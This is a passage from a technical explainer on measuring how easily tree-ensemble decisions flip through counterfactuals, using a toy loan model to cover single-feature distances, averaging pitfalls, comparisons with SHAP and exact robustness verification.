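| 1 | Race | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Gender | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues take the higher fitness for the first two people as evidence that the model has treated them unfairly. Fitness rises slightly more for person 1 than for person 2, but the distance added by freezing the feature is almost twice as large for person 2. The added distance is easier to interpret because, unlike a rise in fitness, an increase of 0.1 means the same for everyone.

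An exact search never gives a negative freezing cost, since freezing a feature only removes options. An evolutionary search might, if it happens to find a better counterfactual with the feature frozen. Mothilal and colleagues apply the same idea to success rates. Their "sufficiency" is the success rate with all features free minus the success rate with one feature frozen.

### The measures for P1, P2 and P3

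| | P1 | P2 | P3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest counterfactual | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.093 |
| Single-feature distance, income | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.127 |
| Single-feature distance, debt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Income alone can flip the decision | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| Debt alone can flip the decision | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| Income changes in the nearest counterfactual | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
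| Debt changes in the nearest counterfactual | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| Freezing cost, income | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| Freezing cost, debt | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 |

This model has only two features, so when income is frozen, only debt can change. P1's nearest counterfactual is 0.15 away when both features can change and 0.30 away when only debt can, so freezing income increases the distance by 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. In a model with more features, the remaining ones can change together, so each frozen feature needs its own search for the nearest counterfactual.

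Income is the easier feature to exploit by three of the measures, but the size of the difference varies. The average change needed is only about a third larger for debt than for income, yet income changes three times as often in the nearest counterfactuals. For P2, changing debt instead of income would increase the distance by only 0.02, but only income is counted because the nearest counterfactual changes income alone. The flip rate is the same for both features because either can flip every decision if it moves far enough.

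The most direct measure of a feature's robustness is the single-feature distance, the smallest change to that feature alone that flips the prediction. For testing whether a model depends on a particular feature, it is more useful to measure how much farther away the nearest counterfactual is when that feature is held fixed. This increase is small whenever changing other features can flip the prediction over an equally short distance.

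### An exact scan of one feature

The single-feature distance is also the easiest of the distances to calculate exactly. As in CPCF, the solver method by Khouna and colleagues, only the interval that contains a value matters. If all other features stay fixed, the output can therefore change only at the thresholds of the feature that moves, and it is enough to test one value in each of its intervals:

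1. Collect the thresholds for the feature from all the trees, sort them and remove duplicates.
2. Cut the intervals down to the permitted feature range, and drop any that are now empty.
3. In each remaining interval, take the permitted value closest to the original one.
4. Run the input through the ensemble with each of these values.
5. Return the smallest change that gives a different class, divided by the width of the feature's full range. If no value changes the class, report that the feature can't flip this decision within its range.

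For P1, the income thresholds are 40 and 60. At an income of 41, the sum is −1 and the bank still refuses. At 61, the sum is 1 and the bank approves, so the single-feature distance for income is 0.25, or 0.26 if income changes in whole units. For debt, the scan tests 20 and 10, which give sums of −1.5 and 0.5. The bank approves at 10, so the distance is 0.30. Computing all the single-feature distances in the table above takes 12 predictions.

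In scikit-learn, a value exactly on a threshold belongs to the interval below it, while in XGBoost it belongs to the interval above. For a categorical feature, the program tries each of the other categories. If the data store the feature as several yes-or-no columns, the program has to change these columns together, or it will test an applicant with two occupations or none.

Testing only the two ends of a feature's range can miss a change that flips the decision. Suppose the bank adds a fourth tree that gives −3 to incomes above 80 and 0 to all others, perhaps because of a few odd cases in the training data. P2 would then get the loan with an income of 61 but not with an income of 0 or 100, so a test of the two ends would find nothing, although the single-feature distance is still 0.08. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which tests models that detect network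 attacks, raises the same concern about SimBA, a search that tries only the two ends of each feature's interval. A second search that took the thresholds into account made little difference there, but only running it could show that.

The scan takes little computation because the numbers of intervals are added instead of multiplied. Ten features with twenty thresholds each create about 17 trillion cells, but a scan of all ten needs only 200 predictions per input. In a large forest, the program can save more time by keeping a running total of the trees' outputs. When a value crosses a threshold, the program needs to update only the trees that contain that threshold, because no other tree's output can change. A forest of 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each has 499,500 splits, so a scan of every feature takes at most about half a million passes through a single tree, compared with about 50 million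 for one CoGS run on a forest with the same number of trees.

An evolutionary search is useful when several features may change and an exact solver would be too slow, or when the program can't read the trees. Without access to the trees, the program can also test a feature at many evenly spaced values, but this may miss a narrow interval between two of them where the prediction flips. If the program can read the trees, there is no reason to use an evolutionary search for single-feature distances or flip rates.

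### What ranges and failures do to an average

An average distance can be misleading if some inputs have no counterfactual. Suppose an applicant's income may not exceed 55. P1 and P2 both need an income above 60 if their debt stays the same, so changing income alone can't flip their decisions. Only P3, who needs just over 40, can still get the loan this way.

| Summary for income | Full range | Income at most 55 |
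|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean distance over successes | 0.127 | 0.05 |
| Mean distance, failures coded as 1 | 0.127 | 0.683 |
| Median distance | 0.08 | none, since most inputs fail |

The tighter limit makes the model harder to manipulate through income, but the mean over successes falls from 0.127 to 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the model is less robust to changes in income. The mean falls because the limit excludes the applicants who need the largest changes and leaves only the one who needs the smallest. Any range that rules out large changes can have this effect, and so can a search that tends to miss distant counterfactuals.

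Coding each failure as 1, the largest possible range-scaled change to one feature, moves the average in the right direction, but this choice is arbitrary and accounts for almost all of the resulting 0.683. Coding failures as 0.5 would give an average of 0.35.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) use a score with a similar property for attacks that may change all features. They measure a model's accuracy under attacks of increasing size, up to a chosen maximum, and average the results. An input that withstands the largest attack gets the highest possible score, whether its nearest counterfactual lies just beyond the maximum or does not exist. The maximum plays the same role as the value for failures, and they warn that scores are comparable only if they use the same maximum.

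A median can be calculated without assigning a value to the inputs that fail, as long as fewer than half do, but it can hide a minority of vulnerable inputs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) finds the lowest cost of a change that gets each phishing website past a detector, and uses the median of these costs. With the full set of features, the median was 2 for all the models, although some websites needed only a change of cost 1.

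It is best to report the flip rate and the distance together, along with the permitted range, so that the result is hard to misread. For income up to 55, the report would be "1 of 3 decisions flipped, at a distance of 0.05". *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, on preventing type 2 diabetes, likewise reports the distance separately from the share of people for whom the search returned a counterfactual. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) also treats success and distance as separate quantities, and finds that models of similar accuracy can differ substantially in both.

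A graph can show the share of decisions that flip within each distance. For the full income range, the curve rises to 1/3 at 0.05, 2/3 at 0.08 and 3/3 at 0.25. With the limit of 55, it rises to 1/3 at 0.05 and stays there. The curve shows both the flip rate and the distances, without assigning a made-up distance to decisions that don't flip.

### Scaling by range or by spread

The raw changes in income that flip the decisions for P1, P2 and P3 are 25, 8 and 5, or 12.7 on average. For debt they are 15, 5 and 5, or 8.3 on average. Income looks easier to exploit only after dividing each change by the feature's range, because income's range is twice as wide as debt's.

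Dividing each change by the spread of the data instead of the range can reverse the ranking. If both features had a spread of 10 among the bank's applicants, the average distance would be 1.27 for income and 0.83 for debt, so debt would be the less robust feature. Either scale is reasonable, depending on whether a change should be compared with what is possible or with how much people usually differ.

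The range also depends heavily on outliers. If the program reads the ranges from the data, a single applicant with a debt of 500 would make the debt range ten times as wide and divide every debt distance by ten. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, avoids this problem. CERTIFAI uses it when training data are available, but it is 0 if more than half of the inputs have the same value. This happens with the three applicants, since two have an income of 35 and two have a debt of 25. Rajhans and Khawarev scale by the standard deviation, which is 0 only if all values are equal but is more sensitive to outliers than the median absolute deviation.

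### Which decisions to test

So far, all the applicants started from a refusal. For an engineer who wants to know how people could cheat their way to a loan, that is the right direction. But a small error in the data could also turn an approval into a refusal, and a feature can be robust in one direction and fragile in the other. These are the single-feature distances for the three approved applicants from the LIRE example:

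| | (50, 15) | (75, 30) | (30, 5) | Flip rate | Mean over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | 0.15 | none | 2/3 | 0.125 |
| Debt | 0.10 | none | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.10 |

Income is no longer clearly the less robust feature. Debt now has the lower average, though the two averages cover different applicants. The bank approves any debt when income is above 60, and any income when debt is at most 10, so for each feature there is one applicant whose decision can't be changed by changing that feature alone.

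Real data show similar differences. In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre studied a model that predicts whether people have a high income. Education was the most important feature for turning a high-income prediction into a low one, while capital gains mattered most for turning a low-income prediction into a high one. Sharma and colleagues calculated change frequencies for all inputs regardless of class, which mixes the two directions. Keshtmand and colleagues started only from inputs in the undesired class, such as rejected loans.

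If both directions matter, it makes sense to calculate a separate score for each. *ComplAI* (2022) does this for whole models by averaging the distance to the nearest counterfactual within each class, then reporting the lowest and the average of the class scores. In the loan example, the refused applicants score 0.093 and the approved ones 0.117, so the lowest score is 0.093 and the average is 0.105. Scoring each class separately matters most when one class is much larger than the other. If 95% of applicants got the loan, a plain average over everyone would mostly reflect the approvals.

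The score also depends on which inputs within a class are averaged. Alfeo and colleagues use only inputs that are unusually close to an example of the other class. This is reasonable for finding the features that decide borderline cases, but the average distance in such a sample would make the whole model look fragile. With only P2 and P3, the average single-feature distance for income is 0.065, about half the figure for all three applicants. A random sample of the inputs that the model will receive in use gives a fairer estimate of its robustness.

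### Confidence intervals

A score from a sample of inputs is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the CERScores of three image classifiers, assuming that the distances follow a normal distribution. This assumption is doubtful, because distances can't be negative and a few are often very large. That matters little with their 5,000 images, because the average of so many distances is close to normally distributed. For small samples, the bootstrap is safer. It draws many new samples of the same size from the tested inputs, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them.

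Estimating the flip rate precisely takes a fairly large sample. When one of three decisions flips, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from 6% to 79%, compared with 27% to 40% when a third of 200 decisions flip.

This uncertainty is different from the variation between inputs. Keshtmand and colleagues report change frequencies with standard deviations for a random forest that predicts the severity of traffic accidents. Driving experience came first, at 0.34 ± 0.24, and the cause of the accident second, at 0.33 ± 0.23. The standard deviations measure how much individual accidents differ. With 200 accidents, the standard error of each average is only about 0.02, but that is still larger than the 0.01 gap between the two features, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

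To compare two features, it is better to first subtract one feature's distance from the other's for each input. Debt needs a larger change than income for each of the applicants P1, P2 and P3, by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05, even though the two sets of distances overlap a lot (0.05 to 0.25 for income and 0.10 to 0.30 for debt). These differences vary much less than the distances, so a bootstrap of the differences can detect a gap that comparing two separate intervals would miss.

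## What do the scores reveal about a model's weak points?

P3 would get the loan if their income were just above 40 instead of 35, a single-feature distance of 0.05. This distance alone is not enough to decide whether the model has a fault.

The simplest explanation is that income really matters. A lender has to draw a line somewhere, and decisions about people close to the line will always be easy to flip. The model may instead depend too heavily on income, given how easily applicants can misstate it. Or the line could come from a quirk of the training data and have nothing to do with who repays.

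For an example of a spurious boundary, suppose the bank adds a fourth tree because a few people with incomes between 53 and 54 happened to repay. The tree gives +3 to incomes in that band and 0 to all others. P2, with an income of 52 and a debt of 25, would now get the loan at an income of 53.5 but not at 55, so P2's single-feature distance for income drops from 0.08 to 0.01.

### How to tell the explanations apart

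The most direct check for a spurious boundary is to compare real outcomes on both sides of it. If applicants just below 53 repay as often as those just above it with similar debts, the boundary has no basis. This check requires many applicants close to the boundary and outcomes for both sides, which a bank rarely has for the people it refused.

Another check is to retrain the model on the same data and see whether the boundary is still there. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) warn that a search for the nearest counterfactual may favor points where a retrained forest would decide differently, and that such a counterfactual describes only the noise of the training procedure.

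*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* trained a random forest on artificial data with three informative features and three random ones. The informative features played a part in 84%, 36% and 31% of the counterfactuals, and the random ones in 5%, 7% and 3%. Any boundary on a random feature is spurious, so the forest had some spurious boundaries, though counterfactuals crossed them much less often than boundaries on the informative features. This suggests a third check, in which an engineer could add a column of random numbers to real training data. If a real feature scores about the same as the random column, its boundaries may well be noise too.

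Judging whether a model depends too heavily on a feature requires knowing where the feature's values come from. P3 needs just over 5 more in income to get the loan. If applicants state their own income and the bank checks it only to within 10, P3 could get the loan by overstating it, deliberately or by mistake. The same distance of 0.05 is much less worrying if employers confirm the exact figure. It also helps to train the model without the feature, because if accuracy barely drops, such heavy dependence was unnecessary.

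Sometimes only an expert can judge whether a boundary makes sense. In an example from *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, a random forest classified a company as healthy, but it went bankrupt. The forest classified the counterfactual as bankrupt. The counterfactual had slower asset growth, which is plausible, but it also had a higher gross profit relative to sales and a higher net value per share, which are normally good signs. The paper suggests that this combination might indicate a speculative boom, or that the forest might have learned a spurious association.

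Keshtmand and colleagues found something similar in their traffic accident data. For each of five similar severe accidents involving drivers with more than ten years of experience, they generated ten counterfactuals in which the accident was minor. In 42% of these, the driver had less experience. They suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident, but say experts should investigate before anyone draws firm conclusions. With only five accidents, the pattern seems at least as likely to be a quirk of the forest.

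### CERTIFAI's scores for whole models

The table shows the normalised scores that Sharma and colleagues report for three kinds of model, with test accuracy in brackets. A higher score means the counterfactuals were further from the original inputs. Their support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with a smooth, curved boundary.

| Dataset | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
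| Pima diabetes | 0.074 (73.25%) | 0.387 (81.42%) | 0.486 (98.61%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.80%) | 0.121 (96.50%) | 0.124 (96.50%) |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 (95.67%) | 0.235 (95.67%) | 0.241 (95.67%) |

Sharma and colleagues call the neural network the most robust on all three datasets. But on the breast cancer and iris data its lead over the SVM is tiny, and they give no confidence intervals for these scores. The decision tree's low scores are more convincing. On the diabetes data, they attribute its low score to poor accuracy, which would leave many points close to a boundary. Poor accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since the tree was as accurate as the other models on the iris data and still scored much lower. A single tree can cut out small boxes around a few training examples, which would put extra boundaries close to the data.

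No tree ensemble received a CERScore. The only other models that Sharma and colleagues scored were three neural-network image classifiers: Inception-v3 (1.17), MobileNet (1.08) and ResNet-50 (1.06). A score of 1 means that the counterfactual looks identical to the original image. CLEVER, an earlier robustness score that needs the model's gradients, ranked the three in the same order, although the confidence intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap. A forest may not score as low as a single tree, since averaging many trees can remove the quirks of each one, but every tree also adds thresholds.

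The neural networks' accuracies on tabular data are hard to believe. Good models usually reach roughly 75 to 80% on the Pima diabetes data and 85 to 87% on the adult income data, but Sharma and colleagues report 98.61% and 99.20%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 99.6% on the diabetes data. They kept a fifth of the 768 people for testing, so one mistake would give 99.4% and none would give 100%, which makes 99.6% impossible unless it is an average over several runs. Some of the test data may have ended up in the training data, but the paper doesn't contain enough detail to check. The distances could still be right for the networks they trained, but the results are poor evidence that a network can be both far more accurate and far more robust than the alternatives.

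### Race and gender

Race and gender are easier to interpret than income, because there is rarely a good reason for a model to use them. When Sharma and colleagues let race or gender change, two of the three people whose results they report had a closer counterfactual. They don't say how many of the other 97 people they tested also had one.

They also compared racial groups by their "burden", which is the CERScore calculated only for the members of a group with an unfavourable prediction.

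The burden was highest for Black people and for people whose race was listed as "Other". On average, these groups would have to change more to get a favourable prediction. Sharma and colleagues say this could mean that the model is unfair. They give no such comparison for gender.

A difference in burden can arise even if the model doesn't use race. Suppose P1 and P2 belong to one group and P3 to another. Their nearest counterfactuals are at distances of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05, so the first group's burden is 0.115 and the second's is 0.05. The loan model uses only income and debt, so the gap comes entirely from differences in those features. The gap may still be unfair, for example if one group has lower incomes because of past discrimination, but removing race from the model would not fix it. The test with race free to change is better at detecting direct use of race. It is best to run both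 tests with an exact solver, so that uneven overshoot can't distort the comparison.

### Do counterfactuals and ordinary importance measures agree?

Counterfactuals can be compared with the feature importance measures that most engineers already use. Sharma and colleagues counted how often each feature changed in the counterfactuals for the diabetes data, and found the counts "qualitatively similar" to XGBoost's own importances. Body mass index and glucose ranked highest in both. However, the counterfactuals seem to come from the neural network, while the importances come from a separate XGBoost model, so the agreement is stronger evidence about what predicts diabetes than about either model.

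Keshtmand and colleagues made a fairer comparison by calculating both measures, the change frequency and SHAP, for the same random forest. SHAP is a popular importance measure based on Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is how much adding its value changes the model's output, averaged over every possible order of adding the input's features. Features not yet added take their values from other rows, called the background.

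Credit score ranked first on both measures for loan approvals, followed by the length of the loan and the amount. For traffic accidents, the top three on both were driving experience, the cause of the accident and the type of junction, in different orders. The correlation between the two measures' published ranks is about 0.75 for loans and 0.77 for accidents. The rankings for small groups of accidents differed more from the overall ranking. The correlation between a group's change frequencies and the overall ones was 0.35 for the experienced drivers and 0.50 for a group of inexperienced ones. Each group contained only five accidents, so some of this difference is probably due to chance.

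Mothilal and colleagues found much less agreement. For 200 test inputs from each of three datasets, they took the three features ranked highest by SHAP or by LIME, another importance measure, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions near the input. They measured each feature's necessity (the success rate when only that feature may change) and sufficiency (the drop in the success rate when it is frozen).

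In the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the three most important features had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. When the search could change only the features outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time. The comparison is a little unfair, since the search could change 17 features in this case but only one when measuring necessity. Still, it shows that if an engineer protected only the top three features, an attacker could flip nearly every decision by changing the rest.

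Sufficiency was close to zero for the German credit and adult income data, so freezing a top feature hardly ever prevented the search from finding a counterfactual. The main exception was a dataset from the company LendingClub, which includes the company's own loan grade, based partly on the applicant's credit score. Changing the grade alone was almost always enough to flip the decision when the search had to find only one counterfactual. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also finds that many common importance measures do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

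The number of features may explain part of the difference between these studies. In the German credit data, when the search had to find varied counterfactuals, the correlation between how often a feature changed and its SHAP or LIME score was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. The two features that changed most often ranked only 13th and 18th by LIME. A search for varied counterfactuals has to change less important features once it has used the more important ones, and with 20 features it has many to choose from.

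### Shapley values with counterfactuals

SHAP normally takes its background from the training data, so it compares a rejected applicant with a typical one. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use the applicant's counterfactuals instead. For a set of features S, they define

v(S) = average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a counterfactual,

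and a feature's score is the average of v(S with j) − v(S) over all orders in which the program can add the features. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* proposes nearly the same calculation for a single counterfactual, and calls the result CounterShapley. It also offers a faster method that makes the changes one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the output most.

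For P1, the counterfactual (41, 20) raises the sum of the trees' outputs from −3.5 to 1. Income adds 2.5 and debt adds 2, whichever changes first, so income gets 2.5 of the 4.5 points, or 56%, and debt gets 44%. The change frequency would be the same for both features, because both changed.

Albini and colleagues tested their method on XGBoost models for two loan datasets and one wine-quality dataset, with up to 4,000 rejected inputs each. As background data, they used the 100 nearest rows that the model had put in the other class. They simulated people who change only their highest-scoring features until the decision flips, and measured how far each feature moved relative to the training data. On all three datasets, their scores led to smaller changes than ordinary SHAP more often than larger ones. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that their method chose whether to raise or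 lower each feature for each person, while ordinary SHAP had to use the same direction for everyone.

They also criticise change frequencies because a feature the model ignores can still get a high score. This can happen if the search copies values from real rows, where that feature tends to change together with one the model uses. An exact search without a plausibility rule avoids these and other useless changes.

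### Do the scores match what experts expect?

*Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure* (Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, 2023) compares counterfactual importance with human judgement. Its data cover over 650 production tests from a company that makes tissue-paper machines. Experts rated each feature's importance for the bulk and the strength of the paper as low, medium or high. They gave high ratings for both to the type of product, the number of layers and whether the raw paper is structured.

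Alfeo and colleagues scored each feature by how often restoring its original value in a counterfactual brought back the original class. They sorted the features by score and split them into high, medium and low to compare them with experts' ratings. The scores matched those ratings better than SHAP did in most configurations. The model was a neural network, so this result may not carry over to trees. On five public datasets without expert ratings, the rankings were close to SHAP's, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.96, where 1 means identical.

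Agreement with experts is an imperfect test of the score, because the experts rated how much each feature matters for paper, while the score measures how much it affects the network's decisions. If the network has learned something wrong, an accurate score should disagree with the experts. Some disagreement is likely for paper strength, where the network's average F1 score was only 0.71 (1 would be perfect). These disagreements are the most useful part of the comparison for an engineer, since a feature that often flips decisions but that experts consider unimportant is a good candidate for a spurious boundary.

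### What does a robustness score add to importance?

Forel and colleagues compared counterfactuals with permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when the values in one column are shuffled. They used random forests of 100 trees and an exact solver, and averaged the size of the change to each feature. They described the two measures, after scaling, as "very similar" on all datasets, but they show this in graphs and give no correlation. Some differences came from limits on how features could change, such as an age group that could only go up.

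Single-feature distance is worth computing, even though it requires thousands of searches and shuffling a column takes much less computation, because the two methods measure different things. Two banks might both approve anyone with an income above 40. At the first, half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 60. At the second, half earn 39 and half earn 41. Shuffling the incomes would change about half of the decisions at both banks, so income is equally important at each. But the single-feature distance is 0.20 at the first bank and 0.01 at the second, where a small error or lie about income is enough to flip any decision.

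The average change that Forel and colleagues used would also be misleading here. It is 20 times larger at the first bank, so someone who took a large average change as a sign of a weak point would pick the wrong bank. It is better to report how often a feature changes separately from how far it moves. In Keshtmand and colleagues' loan data, the credit score changed in 76% of the counterfactuals, but in fewer when the researchers counted only large changes. That makes the credit score a more serious weak point than if every flip had required a large change.

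Permutation importance can also miss a narrow spurious boundary. In the example with the fourth tree, only incomes between 53 and 54 get the extra 3 points. If 1% of applicants have such an income, shuffling the column puts only about 1% of applicants in that band, so the tree barely affects the importance of income. Yet it reduces P2's distance from 0.08 to 0.01. A feature with low importance but a very short distance for some inputs is worth checking for such a boundary.

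The list of features to check may be fairly short. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples for a tree ensemble tend to change the same small set of features.

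## If no counterfactual is found, is the feature safe?

Anyone can confirm that a counterfactual changes the model's decision by running it through the model. If a heuristic search finds no counterfactual, that doesn't prove the decision can't change, because the search may have missed one.

Distances have the same problem, because a heuristic search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If a search for P1 stops at 0.25 when the true distance is 0.15, it overstates the distance by two thirds. Someone who wants a good robustness score has little reason to search harder.

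For one input and one feature, the exact scan of the thresholds shows whether a counterfactual exists. An exact solver does the same for several features, if it finishes. Finding no counterfactual is less conclusive when the program can't read the trees, the solver runs out of time, or the question covers more than the tested inputs.

### One model, two very different scores

Rajhans and Khawarev tested XGBoost models and random forests that detect phishing websites and network attacks. Their score is a model's average accuracy as its inputs are changed by increasing amounts, in these tests up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 in one test and 0.362 in another. Its accuracy on unchanged data was 0.981, so the first test found almost no changes that lowered its accuracy.

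The first test estimates the slope of the model's output from tiny changes to each feature, so, like gradient descent, it has no direction to follow inside a flat cell. The second test doesn't need a slope because it tries random changes and keeps those that help.

| Data | XGBoost, slope test | XGBoost, random test | Random forest, slope test | Random forest, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
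| Network attacks (UNSW-NB15) | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| Attacks on connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

The choice of test even affects which model looks better. XGBoost beats the random forest on all four datasets in the slope test, but on only one in the random test. The gap between XGBoost's two scores is unlikely to be due to chance, since it averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset over five repetitions with different random seeds.

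Running a search for longer doesn't always show whether its result can be trusted. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score didn't change when Rajhans and Khawarev gave the slope test ten times as many steps. A stable score can mean that the search has found every counterfactual or that it is unable to find any.

The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different numbers of predictions, and some of the changes may have produced combinations that no real website or connection could have. Rajhans and Khawarev say that the random test reveals "genuine vulnerability", but it is a heuristic too, so the true score could be lower still. They also retrained the phishing model on altered inputs from the random test. Its score on that test rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but its score on the slope test fell from 0.977 to 0.928. I would trust the random test more on whether the retraining helped,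 but a model may well do better on the test that supplied its training examples than on others.

### Proving that no counterfactual is close

Showing that a model is robust at an input requires a lower bound, a distance within which no counterfactual exists. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) calculate such bounds without checking every cell, and measure distance by the largest change to any single feature instead of the sum of the changes. By this measure, P1's nearest counterfactual is 0.10 away, because income changes by 0.05 of its range and debt by 0.10.

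Suppose we want to know if the bank would approve any application within 0.08 of P1. Income can then vary from 27 to 43 and debt from 21 to 29. Within these limits:

- Tree 1 gives +1 at best, for an income above 40.
- Tree 2 always gives −1, because debt stays above 20.
- Tree 3 always gives −1, because income stays below 60 and debt above 10.

The highest possible sum is −1, so the bank refuses every application within 0.08. At a distance of 0.10, debt can fall to 20 and Tree 2 can give +1. This raises the highest possible sum to 1, so the proof correctly fails.

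Adding up each tree's best leaf is quick but can be too cautious. For example, one tree might give +1 to incomes up to 30 and −1.5 to all others, while a second gives +1 to incomes above 40 and −1.5 to all others. Their best leaves add up to 2, but no income can reach both leaves, and the highest sum any income can get is −0.5.

Chen and colleagues rule out such contradictions with a graph. Each leaf within reach is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if a single input can reach both. A clique is a group of nodes all joined to each other. If a clique contains one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all its leaves at once. Checking pairs is enough because leaves are boxes, and when every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group has a point in common. The loan model's seven leaves form eight such cliques, which are the possible combinations counted in the first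 section.

A large ensemble has too many cliques to list, so the method works in levels. It puts the trees into small groups, lists the cliques within each group, and adds up each group's best value. This ignores contradictions between groups, so the resulting bound may still be too cautious, but it is always safe. The next level merges groups and tightens the bound. The user can stop at any level, and the last level gives the exact answer.

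The table shows average distances for boosted models, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The exact figures for forest cover and particle physics come from 50 inputs and the other figures from 500.

| Data | Proven lower bound | Exact distance | Found by a heuristic search | Time for lower bound | Time for exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
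| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| Forest cover | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 3.4 s | 6 minutes |
| Particle physics | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 minutes |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |

Even when the exact distance is unknown, it must lie between the lower bound and the heuristic result. For breast cancer, that range is 0.208 to 0.221, which is narrow enough for most purposes. For web spam, it is 0.0005 to 0.027, so an engineer would know only that at least one of the two methods had performed badly. In fact, the heuristic search had overstated the distance by a factor of about 35.

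A weak search can also hide an improvement. Chen and colleagues tested a second web spam model, trained to resist small changes. The exact distance was 0.015, about 20 times that of the first model, but the distance found by the heuristic search didn't double.

These lower bounds also hold for range-scaled distance, because a sum of absolute changes can't be smaller than its largest term. But they may be far below the true distance if the nearest counterfactual changes many features a little.

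The same method can check a box of any shape. If the box lets one feature take any value and keeps the rest fixed, the method can prove that this feature alone can't change the decision for that input. The exact scan does this with less work, so the clique method is more useful for a group of features, such as everything an applicant could misstate.

The solver may leave some inputs undecided, and it's best to count them separately. Suppose an engineer tests whether changing income, job and housing together can flip the decision for each of 200 applicants. The solver finds a counterfactual for 60, proves that none exists for 110, and runs out of time on the other 30. The flip rate is then between 30% and 45%. Treating the undecided applicants as robust would give 30%, the bottom of that range.

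Newer verifiers can handle a wider range of questions. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Veritas as the state of the art among clique-based methods. Devos and colleagues introduced Veritas in 2021 and extended it to models with more than two classes in 2024. It can also compare the outputs for two different inputs, and it keeps improving its answer until it runs out of time.

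### From the tested inputs to all inputs

Even exact results for every tested input can miss a weakness at untested ones. The bank approves everyone with a debt of at most 10, whatever their income. If all the tested applicants had such low debts, the flip rate for income would be zero, even though P1, P2 and P3 can all get the loan by changing only their income.

A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs anywhere in the input space differ only in those features and get different classes. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, developed a method to check this. Varshney and colleagues also require a confidence gap g, so the model must give one input a probability of at least 0.5 + g and the other at most 0.5 − g. With a g of 0.1, for example, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't count.

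To apply this to the loan model, we can turn each sum s into a probability of approval with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)):

| | Debt up to 10 | Debt 10 to 20 | Debt above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income up to 40** | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| **Income 40 to 60** | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| **Income above 60** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Changing income alone means moving up or down a column. The middle column allows the largest g because it contains both 0.18 and 0.95. These values are 0.32 below and 0.45 above 0.5, so g can be at most 0.32. Changing debt alone means moving along a row. The middle row, with 0.95 and 0.27, allows the largest g, which is 0.23.

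If g is 0.25, the model is therefore sensitive to income but not to debt. Changing the debt alone would never turn a confident refusal into a confident approval, even for an application nobody has tested. This is a much stronger result than a search that finds no counterfactual. It doesn't rule out less confident flips, and changing the debt can still flip the decision for all three of our applicants.

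### Why this is hard, and how SViM does it

According to Varshney and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues proved that checking sensitivity is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more. Varshney and colleagues extended the proof to trees of depth 1, which each have only one split. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number has a yes-or-no feature and a tree that outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more feature, the switch, has a tree that outputs −11.5 when it is off and −10.5 when it is on. Choosing 3 and 8 gives a total of −0.5 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on, so the switch changes the class. If the chosen numbers add up to 10 or less, the total is negative either way, and if they add up to 12 or more, it is positive either way. The model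 is therefore sensitive to the switch only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 11.

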